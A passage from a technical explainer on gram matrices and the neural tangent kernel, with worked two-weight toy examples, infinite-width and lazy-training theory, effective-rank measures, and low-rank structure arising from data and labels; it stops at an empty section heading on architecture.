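# Gram matrices and neural tangent kernels as summaries of deep network training

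## What are gram matrices and the neural tangent kernel?

A gram matrix is a table of the inner products between every pair of vectors in a set. An inner product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. In the study of neural networks, each vector usually belongs to one data point, so a thousand images give a table with a thousand rows and columns, however many weights the network has. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the gram matrix that governs how a network's outputs change as training updates its weights. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it to study training in the space of functions that a network computes, instead of the space of its weights.

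A large network has billions of weights. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) regard a theory that tracks each weight in a practical system as close to hopeless. They look instead to coarse statistics, much as the gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. Gram matrices are candidates for such statistics.

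### A network and its Jacobian

A neural network is a function f(x; w) of an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and a long list of weights w. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The outputs of a middle layer are its activations.

Training needs a dataset of inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, and a loss that measures how far the outputs are from the targets. A common choice is the squared loss, L = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². The difference rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is the residual on data point i. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts η times the gradient from the weights, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

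A simple example is the network f(x) = w₂w₁x, which has two layers of one neuron each and no non-linear function. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the targets are 3 and 6, and the weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The outputs are then 2 and 4, and the residuals are −1 and −2.

The Jacobian J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, with one row per output and one column per weight. Here the derivative of f(x) is w₂x with respect to w₁ and w₁x with respect to w₂. So J has the rows (w₂, w₁) and (2w₂, 2w₁), which are (2, 1) and (4, 2) at the current weights. For a network with C outputs, J has C rows per input, so it has NC rows on a dataset of N inputs.

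### Gram matrices of inputs, activations, gradients and weights

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the vectors are the rows of a matrix A, their gram matrix is AAᵀ, where the transpose Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped.

The simplest gram matrix in a network compares the raw inputs. Each hidden layer has two more. The feature kernel compares the data points' activations in that layer, and the gradient kernel compares their backpropagated gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a change in the layer. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) base their account of training on these two families of kernels in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*.

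For a layer with weight matrix W, the weight gram matrix WᵀW has one row and one column for each input coordinate of the layer, rather than for each data point. Multiplying an input v by W gives a vector with squared length vᵀWᵀWv, so WᵀW shows which input directions the layer amplifies. The other weight gram matrix, WWᵀ, gives the corresponding information about output directions.

| Gram matrix | What it compares | In the two-weight network | At w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 |
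|---|---|---|---|
| Input | inputs 1 and 2 | rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) | (1, 2), (2, 4) |
| Feature kernel | hidden activations w₁ and 2w₁ | w₁² times the input gram matrix | (1, 2), (2, 4) |
| Gradient kernel | gradients w₂ and w₂ | w₂² in every entry | (4, 4), (4, 4) |
| Weight gram | columns of one layer's weights | w₁² and w₂² | 1 and 4 |
| NTK | rows of the Jacobian | (w₁² + w₂²) times the input gram matrix | (5, 10), (10, 20) |

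### How the NTK moves the outputs

The NTK is K = JJᵀ, where row i of J is the gradient of f(xᵢ) with respect to all the weights. Its entry for data points i and j is the inner product of their two gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes the NTK as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny change in the weights.

Its role in training follows from three short steps.

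1. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is Jᵀr, where r is the list of residuals, so one step of gradient descent changes the weights by Δw = −ηJᵀr.
2. For a small change in the weights, the outputs change by approximately Δf = JΔw.
3. Putting the two together gives Δf ≈ −ηJJᵀr = −ηKr.

The change in f(xᵢ) is −η times the sum over training examples j of Kᵢⱼrⱼ, so Kᵢⱼ determines how strongly the residual on example j affects the output at xᵢ. The same formula applies when xᵢ is not in the training data. For losses other than the squared loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to each output replaces the residual.

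In the small network, take η = 0.01. The formula predicts that the outputs rise by 0.25 and 0.5, to 2.25 and 4.5. Doing the step by hand gives new weights of 1.1 and 2.05, whose product is 2.255, so the true outputs are 2.255 and 4.51. The gap arises because step 2 drops the product of the two weight changes (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005), and it shrinks with the square of the learning rate. If the step uses only the data point x = 2, the predicted rise is 0.4 at that point and 0.2 at x = 1, even though the step did not train on x = 1.

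Bordelon and Pehlevan write the NTK as a sum with one term for each layer of weights. Each term is the entry-by-entry product of the feature kernel at the layer's input and the gradient kernel at its output. In the two-weight network, the first layer contributes w₂² times the input gram matrix and the second contributes w₁² times the same matrix. Their sum is the NTK in the table.

The NTK above was proportional to the input gram matrix only because the network was so simple. *Notes on Neural Tangent Kernels*, a set of worked toy models, includes a single neuron with a quadratic activation and a bias, f(x) = w₂(w₁x + b)². At w₁ = 1, b = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, on the inputs 1 and −1, its NTK has the rows (77.0625, 0.5625) and (0.5625, 8.0625). The inner product of the raw inputs is negative, −1, but a gradient step on one input that raises its output also slightly raises the output at the other.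 A residual at x = 1 also moves the output there nearly ten times as far as an equal residual at x = −1 moves the output at x = −1. These effects depend on the architecture and the current weights as well as the inputs.

### Modes, and the link to curvature

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that keeps its direction when the matrix multiplies it, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which its length changes. A gram matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors are at right angles to one another (or can be chosen to be, where eigenvalues are equal). For a kernel over N data points and one output, an eigenvector is a list of N numbers, one for each point. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, points out that this makes it a function on the dataset. Each eigenvector is a mode of the kernel, and its eigenvalue is the mode's strength.

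In the example, K turns (1, 2) into (25, 50), so (1, 2) is a mode with eigenvalue 25, which is 5(w₁² + w₂²) in terms of the weights. The other mode is (2, −1), with eigenvalue 0. Under the squared loss, one small step multiplies the part of the residual along a mode by approximately 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. The residual (−1, −2) lies along the first mode and shrinks by about a quarter. A residual along (2, −1) would not shrink, because the formula for f makes the output at 2 twice the output at 1, whatever the weights. When every eigenvalue is positive, any pattern of residuals can be corrected by some small change to the weights.

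Multiplying J and its transpose in the other order gives JᵀJ, which has one row and one column per weight. In a large network it is far bigger than the NTK, but it has the same non-zero eigenvalues. If JJᵀv = λv with λ not zero, then multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀv) = λ(Jᵀv), so Jᵀv is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. (It cannot be the zero vector, or λv would be zero too.) The same argument works starting from an eigenvector of JᵀJ. Each mode over the data points with a non-zero eigenvalue therefore has a partner direction in the space of weights. In the example, JᵀJ has the rows (20, 10) and (10, 5), and the partner of (1, 2) is the weight direction (2, 1), again with eigenvalue 25.

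JᵀJ describes part of the curvature of the loss. The full curvature matrix is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) splits the Hessian into two parts. The Gauss–Newton part uses only first derivatives of the network, and for the squared loss it is exactly JᵀJ. The remainder contains the network's second derivatives, each multiplied by the loss's derivative with respect to an output, so it vanishes once the network fits its data exactly. For the two-weight network, the Hessian has rows (20, 5) and (5, 5). Its two off-diagonal entries are 5 lower than those of JᵀJ, and its top eigenvalue is about 21.5 instead of 25. The difference disappears when w₁w₂ reaches 3. Dauphin and colleagues caution against routinely dropping the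 remainder, because it contains the information about how the NTK will change.

For the squared loss, the Gauss–Newton matrix is also the Fisher information matrix, which statisticians use to measure how much a model's predictions change when its parameters do. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) therefore treats the NTK and the Fisher matrix as duals with essentially the same non-zero eigenvalues. Some papers divide by the number of data points and others do not, so eigenvalues from different papers may not be directly comparable.

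Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, use this link to study curvature through the NTK, which they find simpler to analyze. For two-layer networks without non-linear functions, and inputs that vary equally in all directions, they prove that the top eigenvalue is proportional to the sum of the two layers' largest squared singular values (the largest factor by which each layer can multiply a vector's squared length). With one neuron per layer, this reduces to the 5(w₁² + w₂²) above, except that they divide by the number of data points. An earlier formula used the larger of the two squares instead of the sum. Singh and colleagues say the results differ because the earlier formula treats each layer's curvature in isolation. The small example supports this explanation, since deleting the two entries of 10 that couple w₁ to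 w₂ lowers the top eigenvalue of JᵀJ from 25 to 20.

### Rank and effective rank

The exact rank of a gram matrix is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues. The NTK of the two-weight network has rank one, so a single mode accounts for everything the network does. Matrices from real networks are rarely this simple. They may have a few large eigenvalues and a long spectral tail of small ones, none exactly zero. The exact rank is then full, even though most of the modes hardly matter. Several measures, each called effective rank, estimate how many modes do matter.

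Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, divide the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) by the largest eigenvalue. The number of eigenvalues at least half as large as the largest is never more than twice this ratio, so the ratio limits how many strong modes there can be. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, use entropy instead. They divide each singular value (for a gram matrix, each eigenvalue) by the total to get weights pₖ that sum to one, compute the entropy −Σ pₖ log pₖ, and take its exponential. The result ranges from 1, when only one eigenvalue is non-zero, to the exact rank, when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

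Roy and Vetterli illustrate their measure with a four-by-four matrix that one can read as the gram matrix of four unit vectors arranged in a ring. Neighbours have inner product ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1, and opposite vectors have inner product ρ². The eigenvalues are (1 + ρ)², (1 − ρ)², and 1 − ρ², which appears twice.

| ρ | Eigenvalues | Exact rank | Trace ÷ largest eigenvalue | Exponential of entropy |
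|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 | 4 | 1.78 | 3.08 |
| 0.9 | 3.61, 0.19, 0.19, 0.01 | 4 | 1.11 | 1.49 |

As the vectors become more alike, both measures fall towards 1 while the exact rank stays at 4. At ρ = 0.5, however, the trace ratio is below 2 and the entropy measure is above 3, because the trace ratio depends only on the top eigenvalue's share of the total, while the entropy also depends on how the rest is spread out. The trace ratio never exceeds the entropy measure. An effective rank of ten therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

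### Why these matrices count as a higher-level view

Each entry of the NTK is a sum of contributions from every weight in the network, so the individual contributions can't be recovered from it. Swapping the values of w₁ and w₂ in the small example leaves the kernel unchanged. The kernel still describes which examples' outputs move together under training, and how far. Bordelon and Pehlevan state the strongest form of the aim, which is to describe training purely in terms of representations, independently of the weights.

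This independence has limits, because the NTK of a finite network, called the empirical NTK, depends on the choice of data points and the current weights, and it generally changes slightly with each gradient step. It is also difficult to compute. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists as one of the kernel's difficulties that it is a sum over all the parameters, which number in the trillions for the strongest networks.

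Training falls into two regimes, depending on how much the kernel changes over the whole run. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that the NTK stays nearly constant, as Jacot and colleagues proved for suitably scaled networks in the limit of infinite width. In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, the hidden representations change substantially and the NTK changes with them. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) compares the lazy regime to linear response in physics, where a system reacts in proportion to a small push. It adds that a fixed kernel cannot capture the reorganisation of internal representations that practical deep networks depend on.

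## When does one fixed kernel determine how a network trains?

The formula Δf ≈ −ηKr describes one small step of training, which generally changes the kernel slightly. If the kernel stayed the same, a single matrix computed before training would determine every later output. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel does stay the same in fully connected networks, where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, as the width (the number of neurons in each hidden layer) goes to infinity.

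### The infinite-width theorem

The theorem assumes that every weight starts as an independent random draw with variance 1, and that each neuron divides the weighted sum of its inputs by the square root of the number of inputs. Without this division, signals would grow with the width. If the non-linear function is sufficiently smooth, then in the infinite-width limit every random initialisation gives the same NTK, and the NTK stays constant over any fixed stretch of training.

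The limiting kernel depends on the inputs, the depth, the non-linear function and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the labels. It keeps the outputs separate, so a wide network with ten outputs behaves like ten single-output networks that train independently.

A wider version of the two-weight network shows why the kernel stops changing. With m neurons, the network is f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼbⱼx, where bⱼ and aⱼ are the first-layer and second-layer weights of neuron j. The output is still a slope s times x, with s = (1/√m) Σ aⱼbⱼ, and the NTK is still a number k times the input Gram matrix, with k = (1/m) Σ (aⱼ² + bⱼ²). Because k is an average over neurons, it approaches a fixed value as m grows. If the aⱼ have variance 4 and the bⱼ have variance 1, that value is 5, and the starting slope has a typical size of 2 at any width. The original network also started with k = 5 and s = 2.

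Fitting the targets requires a slope of 3. The derivative of s with respect to aⱼ is bⱼ/√m, so each weight moves by an amount proportional to 1/√m. Each neuron's contribution to the slope changes by about 1/m, because the output formula has another factor of 1/√m. But all m contributions change in the same direction, so together they raise the slope by 1. In the kernel, by contrast, the changes mostly cancel, because a small change in aⱼ raises aⱼ² for some neurons and lowers it for others, depending on the signs of their weights.

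With infinitely small steps, this cancellation is exact, and k² − 4s²/m stays constant throughout training. Each network in the table starts at k = 5 and s = 2.

| Neurons | Typical move of a first-layer weight | k when the slope reaches 3 | Change in k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 6.71 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 5.02 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 5.0002 | 0.004% |

Jacot and colleagues point out that the same thing happens in deep networks. Each hidden activation changes less as the width grows, but together the changes remain significant, so the lower layers still contribute to learning. They also tested four-layer networks at two widths, using ten random initialisations for each. After 200 steps, the kernel had visibly grown at width 500 but was almost unchanged at width 10,000.

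### Solving the training equation

Time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With a constant K, squared loss and small steps, the residuals obey dr/dt = −Kr, so r(t) = e^(−Kt) r(0). The part of the residual along a mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor e^(−λt), independently of the other modes.

| Eigenvalue | Error left at time 1 | Error left at time 10 | Time until 1% is left |
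|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | less than 10⁻⁴³ | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 46 |

A larger learning rate does not remove these differences. With a top eigenvalue of 10, a learning rate above 0.2 would push the factor 1 − ηλ below −1, and the error in that mode would grow. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the learning rate, and the smallest determines how long a complete fit takes. On a batch of 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Jacot and colleagues found top eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The second mode takes about 42 times as long as the first for the same proportional reduction in error. They suggest this as a reason to stop training early, since modes with small eigenvalues are typically noisier.

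The solution also covers inputs outside the training set. Write κ(x) for the list of kernel entries between a new input x and each training point, y for the targets and f₀ for the network's initial outputs. Then

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + κ(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) (y − f₀),

where I is the identity matrix. If every eigenvalue of K is positive, the exponential vanishes after long training, which leaves

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + κ(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀).

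This is kernel regression, a statistical method much older than the NTK, applied to the initial residuals. For example, we train the original two-weight network only on x = 2, where its output starts at 4 and its target is 6. The kernel entry for (1, 2) is 10 and the entry for (2, 2) is 20. At x = 1, where the output starts at 2, the formula gives 2 + (10/20) × 2 = 3, which is the correct value.

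### Proving that training error reaches zero

A finite network's kernel changes during training, so the exponential solution is only approximate. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) showed in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that training still succeeds as long as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero.

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, which pass positive values through and replace negative values with zero. Training changes only the first layer's weights. The n inputs have length 1 and no two are parallel, which guarantees that the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel, λ₀, is positive.

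1. If m is large enough, the finite network's kernel starts close to the infinite-width one, and its smallest eigenvalue is at least ¾λ₀.
2. The kernel depends on the weights only through which neurons are active on which inputs. If every neuron's weights stay close to their initial values, few neurons switch on or off, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above ½λ₀.
3. As long as it does, the squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). The gradients shrink along with the error, so each neuron's weights travel a limited total distance, proportional to 1/√m.
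4. For large enough m, this distance is shorter than the one that step 2 allows. The weights can therefore never move far enough to break the condition, and the error goes to zero.

Unlike the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, this argument covers infinitely long training and a finite network. However, it needs a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 1,000 training examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. Du and colleagues used only simple probability bounds and expected that better ones would reduce the required width. The proof requires only that the labels be bounded, so it also holds for random labels. It explains why a wide network can fit its training data, but not why it would do well on new data.

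### Comparing networks with their linearised versions

A constant kernel has a counterpart in the space of weights. The linearised network replaces f with its first-order approximation around the initial weights w₀:

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀).

Linearising a network around its initial weights gives a model that is linear in the weights, though usually not in the input x. This model's Jacobian with respect to the weights never changes, so neither does its NTK. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, for squared loss and a small enough learning rate, a network of width n stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearised version throughout training.

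They then measured how much the kernel changed in networks with three hidden layers, training each on 128 MNIST images for about 131,000 steps. The change shrank roughly as 1/n, faster than the theorem guarantees. (In the toy example above, the change in k is about 2/m.) The random differences between a finite network's initial kernel and the infinite-width kernel shrink more slowly, as 1/√n, so at moderate width they cause most of the error in the infinite-width prediction. This explains why the empirical NTK at initialisation predicted training better than the infinite-width kernel did in their experiments.

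Lee and colleagues also found in larger tests that the outputs and loss of the real network closely followed those of the linearised one. One test trained a network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 on 256 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Another trained a residual network, a common type of image classifier, with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. But the learning rates were small, and the gap between the real and linearised networks grew with the size of the dataset. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gap could also grow much larger late in training, because some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target. Lee and colleagues still suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may train in this nearly linear way.

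### Lazy training without great width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, disputed the cause and practical importance of lazy training. They argued that it comes from the scale of the network's output, and that width matters because it usually changes this scale.

Suppose we multiply a model's output by a large constant α and divide the loss by α² to keep the speed of training comparable. To move the scaled output by 1, the original output has to move by only 1/α, so the weights hardly need to change. If the output starts at zero, so that α doesn't magnify the initial error, the weights move by an amount of order 1/α over any fixed training time, and the scaled output stays within order 1/α of the linearised model's. This result holds for any smooth enough model, of any width.

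The two-weight network shows this with one neuron per layer. Let f(x) = αw₂w₁x, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, so the slope starts at 0 and w₁² + w₂² at 4. By the time the slope reaches 3, this sum has risen to 7.2 if α = 1, to 4.04 if α = 10, and to 4.0004 if α = 100. The conserved quantity from the wide network also applies here, with α² in place of m, so in this toy model an output scale of 100 stabilises the kernel exactly as much as a width of 10,000.

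Width alone also doesn't guarantee lazy training. If a two-layer network of width m multiplies its output by 1/m instead of 1/√m, its neurons' weights still change substantially during training, however wide the network is. The infinite-width theorem therefore depends on both width and scaling.

Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the success of practical networks by training each of two widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10 both normally and with its output multiplied by ten million.

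| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11 | lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet | lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did far worse, but they also failed to fit the training images, which they should have been able to do with so many weights. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to poor conditioning, meaning a very large ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues, which leaves many modes almost untrained. Part of the gap in test accuracy may therefore come from slow modes and not from the lack of feature learning. They cite a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that avoided this problem and reached 77.4%. This is much better, but still below the standard networks and two simpler methods with features that do not adapt to the data,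 which reached 82.3% and 84.2%.

These results are consistent with those of Lee and colleagues, who showed that some wide networks closely follow their linearised versions. A network that does so can still classify badly. Chizat and colleagues accept that very wide networks with the usual initialisation become lazy, but say that the networks that perform well are far from this limit.

### How wide is wide enough?

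The infinite-width theorem keeps the depth fixed while the width grows, so the ratio of depth to width goes to zero. Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, let depth and width grow together instead. For fully connected ReLU networks, they calculated how much a diagonal entry of the NTK, K(x, x), varies between random initialisations.

The answer depends on σ², the variance of each initial weight multiplied by the number of inputs to its neuron. In ReLU networks, gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers when σ² is below 2 and grow when it is above 2. Signals travel furthest through a deep network when σ² is 2, a value called the edge of chaos. The average of K(x, x)² divided by the square of the average of K(x, x) would be 1 if every initialisation gave the same K(x, x). For σ² above 2, the formula for this ratio gives the following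 values.

| Depth ÷ width | Example | Ratio | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 layers of width 1,000 | 1.04 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 20 layers of width 200 | 1.45 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 100 layers of width 200 | 6.9 | 240% |
| 1 | 200 layers of width 200 | 56 | 740% |

At σ² = 2, the variation also grows exponentially with the depth-to-width ratio. It matches the values in the table when the input has few dimensions compared with the width, and is smaller otherwise. When σ² is below 2, the ratio that measures this variation tends to 1, so even a deep network starts with a nearly predictable kernel. Similarly, as depth and width grow together, the relative change in K(x, x) from the first gradient step goes to zero for σ² below 2 and to infinity for σ² above 2.

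A constant kernel is therefore plausible in very deep networks of this kind only when σ² is below 2, and even there it isn't guaranteed. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks with 20 layers of width 300 on MNIST using Adam, a variant of gradient descent. The kernel's structure changed considerably during training, even at σ² = 1. The kernel may change little in the first step and still change a lot over thousands of steps.

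In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested three of the practical benefits that should follow if ordinary architectures were close to the infinite-width limit.

One was fast training with natural gradient descent, a method that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Earlier work had proved fast convergence under two conditions: the NTK's smallest eigenvalue is positive, and the Jacobian stays nearly constant within a certain distance of the initial weights. On a toy problem with 16 data points, a width of about 500 was enough to make the smallest eigenvalue clearly positive, but the Jacobian changed too much even at a width of ten million. In theory, this change is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the width, so halving it requires a network 64 times as wide. For a ten-layer residual network on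 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change was many orders of magnitude too large, and adding data made it worse.

This test is demanding because Wenger and colleagues measured the Jacobian at randomly chosen weights at the edge of the permitted region, where real training might never go. If a network fails the test, the guarantee does not apply, but the network may still train like its kernel.

They also tested behaviour directly. In bandit problems, an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and learns the reward only for that action, so it must balance trying uncertain options against using the best one so far. A formula from NTK theory for how much to explore made the algorithm explore almost all the time, and it often did no better than choosing at random. Increasing the network's width from 100 to 1,024 made no noticeable difference. Setting the amount of exploration to a well-chosen constant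 worked best.

The last test concerned forgetting, the loss of accuracy on old tasks after training on new ones. A network in the lazy regime should forget less as it gets wider, because its weights move less. A two-layer network trained on rotated MNIST digits did forget less with greater width. In ten-layer residual networks, width reduced forgetting only when training on each task was short, mainly because the networks had learned less to begin with. When Wenger and colleagues trained them to high accuracy, the benefit disappeared, and the weights still moved far even at widths beyond those normally used.

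Together these results make it unlikely that a fixed kernel describes the full training of ordinary deep networks. The width at which the description becomes accurate depends on the depth, initialisation, output scale, amount of data and length of training. Wenger and colleagues limit their conclusion to current architectures with the NTK scaling, and leave open whether a different scaling would allow a good theory of wide networks.

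### The limit as a solvable reference case

One reply is that an unrealistic model can still be useful. Simon and colleagues list linearised networks among the solvable settings of deep learning theory, and compare such settings to the harmonic oscillator, an idealised spring whose motion can be solved exactly. Few real objects behave exactly like it, but physicists use it to build intuition about many more complicated ones.

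The eigenvalues of the fixed kernel's modes connect an architecture to the functions that the network learns quickly. The kernel also lets researchers calculate what an infinitely wide network would predict without training one, which *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes as helpful for comparing architectures. The fixed-kernel approximation may be more accurate in some practical settings than in others. For example, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which starts from trained weights, is nearly linear.

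Simon and colleagues also note that linearised networks often need more data than real ones, and that training them avoids the difficulties of optimising a non-convex loss (one that can have many separate valleys). Because a fixed kernel also rules out feature learning, they suggest that the NTK limit is the wrong infinite-width limit to study. They favour the one with the smaller output scale, in which even an infinitely wide network learns features.

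## Why are these matrices nearly low rank?

A matrix can have both full exact rank and low effective rank if it has a few large eigenvalues and a long tail of small positive ones. Researchers who measure the NTK usually find a low effective rank. This is consistent with the convergence proof of Du and colleagues, which requires every eigenvalue of the NTK to be positive and therefore requires full exact rank.

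Suppose 1,000 data points have gradients of length 1, and every pair of gradients has inner product 0.5. The kernel then has one eigenvalue of 500.5 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.5. It has full rank and its smallest eigenvalue is well above zero, but its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue is only 2.0. Training removes error in the top mode about a thousand times as fast as in the others. The smaller eigenvalues still matter because together they make up half of the trace, and the entropy measure of effective rank is 63.

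The spectra of real kernels have a similar shape. In *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, Bowman and Montúfar plotted the kernel's spectrum for a small convolutional network on MNIST and for a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 neurons on CIFAR-10. They used batches of 2,000 images and ten random initialisations. Both spectra had a few very large eigenvalues followed by a long tail. For ReLU networks, they cite a proof that the eigenvalues eventually fall off as a power law, so there is no sharp point where the tail ends.

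### Structure from the data

For inputs of length 1, the infinite-width NTK entry for two inputs depends only on their inner product ρ. Murray and colleagues write this entry as a power series with nonnegative coefficients, c₀ + c₁ρ + c₂ρ² + …, and show how to calculate the coefficients from the activation function and the depth.

For a whole dataset with input gram matrix G, the kernel is therefore a sum of matrices. The first has c₀ in every entry, the second is c₁G, and each later one raises the entries of G to a higher power. All are gram matrices, so they have no negative eigenvalues, and adding more of them cannot lower the largest eigenvalue. A bound on the effective rank follows in three steps.

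1. The diagonal entries of G are 1, and they stay 1 when raised to any power. With n data points, the trace of the kernel is n(c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …).
2. The matrix with c₀ in every entry has a single non-zero eigenvalue, nc₀. The kernel's largest eigenvalue is at least this big.
3. The trace divided by the largest eigenvalue is therefore at most (c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …)/c₀, however many data points there are.

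For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, c₀ makes up 43.9% of the sum of the coefficients, so this measure of effective rank is at most 2.3. Therefore, at most 22 eigenvalues can be at least a tenth as large as the top one, however many images the dataset has.

The constant term is not very informative, because its mode just raises or lowers all the outputs together. Murray and colleagues therefore subtract it and repeat the argument using c₁G instead. The effective rank of what remains is at most (c₁ + c₂ + …)/c₁ times that of the input Gram matrix G. If a few patterns account for most of the variation in the inputs, a few modes also account for most of the remaining kernel.

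The table applies both bounds to their coefficients for networks with one hidden layer.

| Activation function | Share of c₀ | Bound on effective rank | Share of c₁ | Multiplier after removing c₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 43.9% | 2.3 | 33.3% | 1.7 |
| Tanh | 41.4% | 2.4 | 50.1% | 1.2 |
| Sigmoid | 91.6% | 1.1 | 8.2% | 1.03 |
| Gaussian (bell curve) | 95.8% | 1.04 | 0% | no bound |

(The text of the paper gives a multiplier of roughly 1.3 for ReLU, but the paper's own coefficients give 1.7.)

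The long positive tail comes from the high-order terms of the same series. If two inputs have an inner product of 0.9, its fiftieth power is about 0.005, while the diagonal entries are still 1. The high-order terms are therefore close to multiples of the identity matrix, which add the same small amount to every eigenvalue. This fails only if two inputs are parallel, the case Du and colleagues exclude. The size of the tail depends on the activation function. For one hidden layer, the ReLU coefficients shrink like p^(−3/2), where p is the power, and the tanh coefficients shrink much faster.

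These bounds apply to fully connected networks at initialisation. Murray and colleagues extend the second to finite width. For ReLU, the first bound still allows up to 56% of the trace to lie outside the top mode.

Skewed data can also make the gradient of the loss nearly low rank. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025), the inputs to a two-layer network are random vectors with extra variance along one direction, the spike. The gradient matrix for the first layer is then close to rank one or two. One component depends mainly on the residuals and the other on the spike. In simulations with 750 data points in 1,000 dimensions, one component stood out when the spike had about 5 times the variance of other directions, and two stood out when it had about 140 times the variance.

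### Structure from the labels

In classification, the network usually has one output per class, called a logit. Bowman and Montúfar credit Vardan Papyan with showing in 2020 that the gradients of the logits cluster by class, and that these clusters produce the large outlying eigenvalues of both the NTK and the Hessian.

A simplified kernel shows why clusters have this effect. It is computed for one output on 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. Each gradient has length 1, and the inner product of two different images' gradients is 0.5 if the images share a class and 0.2 if they don't. If we sort the images by class, the kernel has ten blocks of larger entries along its diagonal.

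| Pattern over the images | Modes | Eigenvalue | Share of trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value on every image | 1 | 230.5 | 23% |
| Constant within each class, averaging zero overall | 9 | 30.5 | 27% |
| Averaging zero within every class | 990 | 0.5 | 50% |

There are exactly ten outliers, one per class. Any target that depends only on the class lies within these ten modes, and the other 990 modes only distinguish between images of the same class.

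Labels can't cause this structure at the start of training, because the initial weights don't depend on them. Any clusters at that stage must come from similarities between the inputs. The labels can strengthen the blocks only later, as the kernel changes.

Neural collapse is an extreme form of clustering that can appear late in a classifier's training. The last hidden layer's activations become nearly identical for all images in a class, and the class averages become equally spaced. That layer's feature kernel then has almost no variation within a block, so its rank is close to the number of classes or lower. The NTK also includes contributions from earlier layers, so collapse in the last layer does not by itself make the NTK low rank.

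Seleznova, Kutyniok and others linked the two ideas in 2023, in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*. They assumed that the NTK has a block structure aligned with the classes, and derived conditions under which training with squared loss leads to neural collapse. Because they assumed the block structure, their proof does not explain why it forms.

### Structure from the architecture

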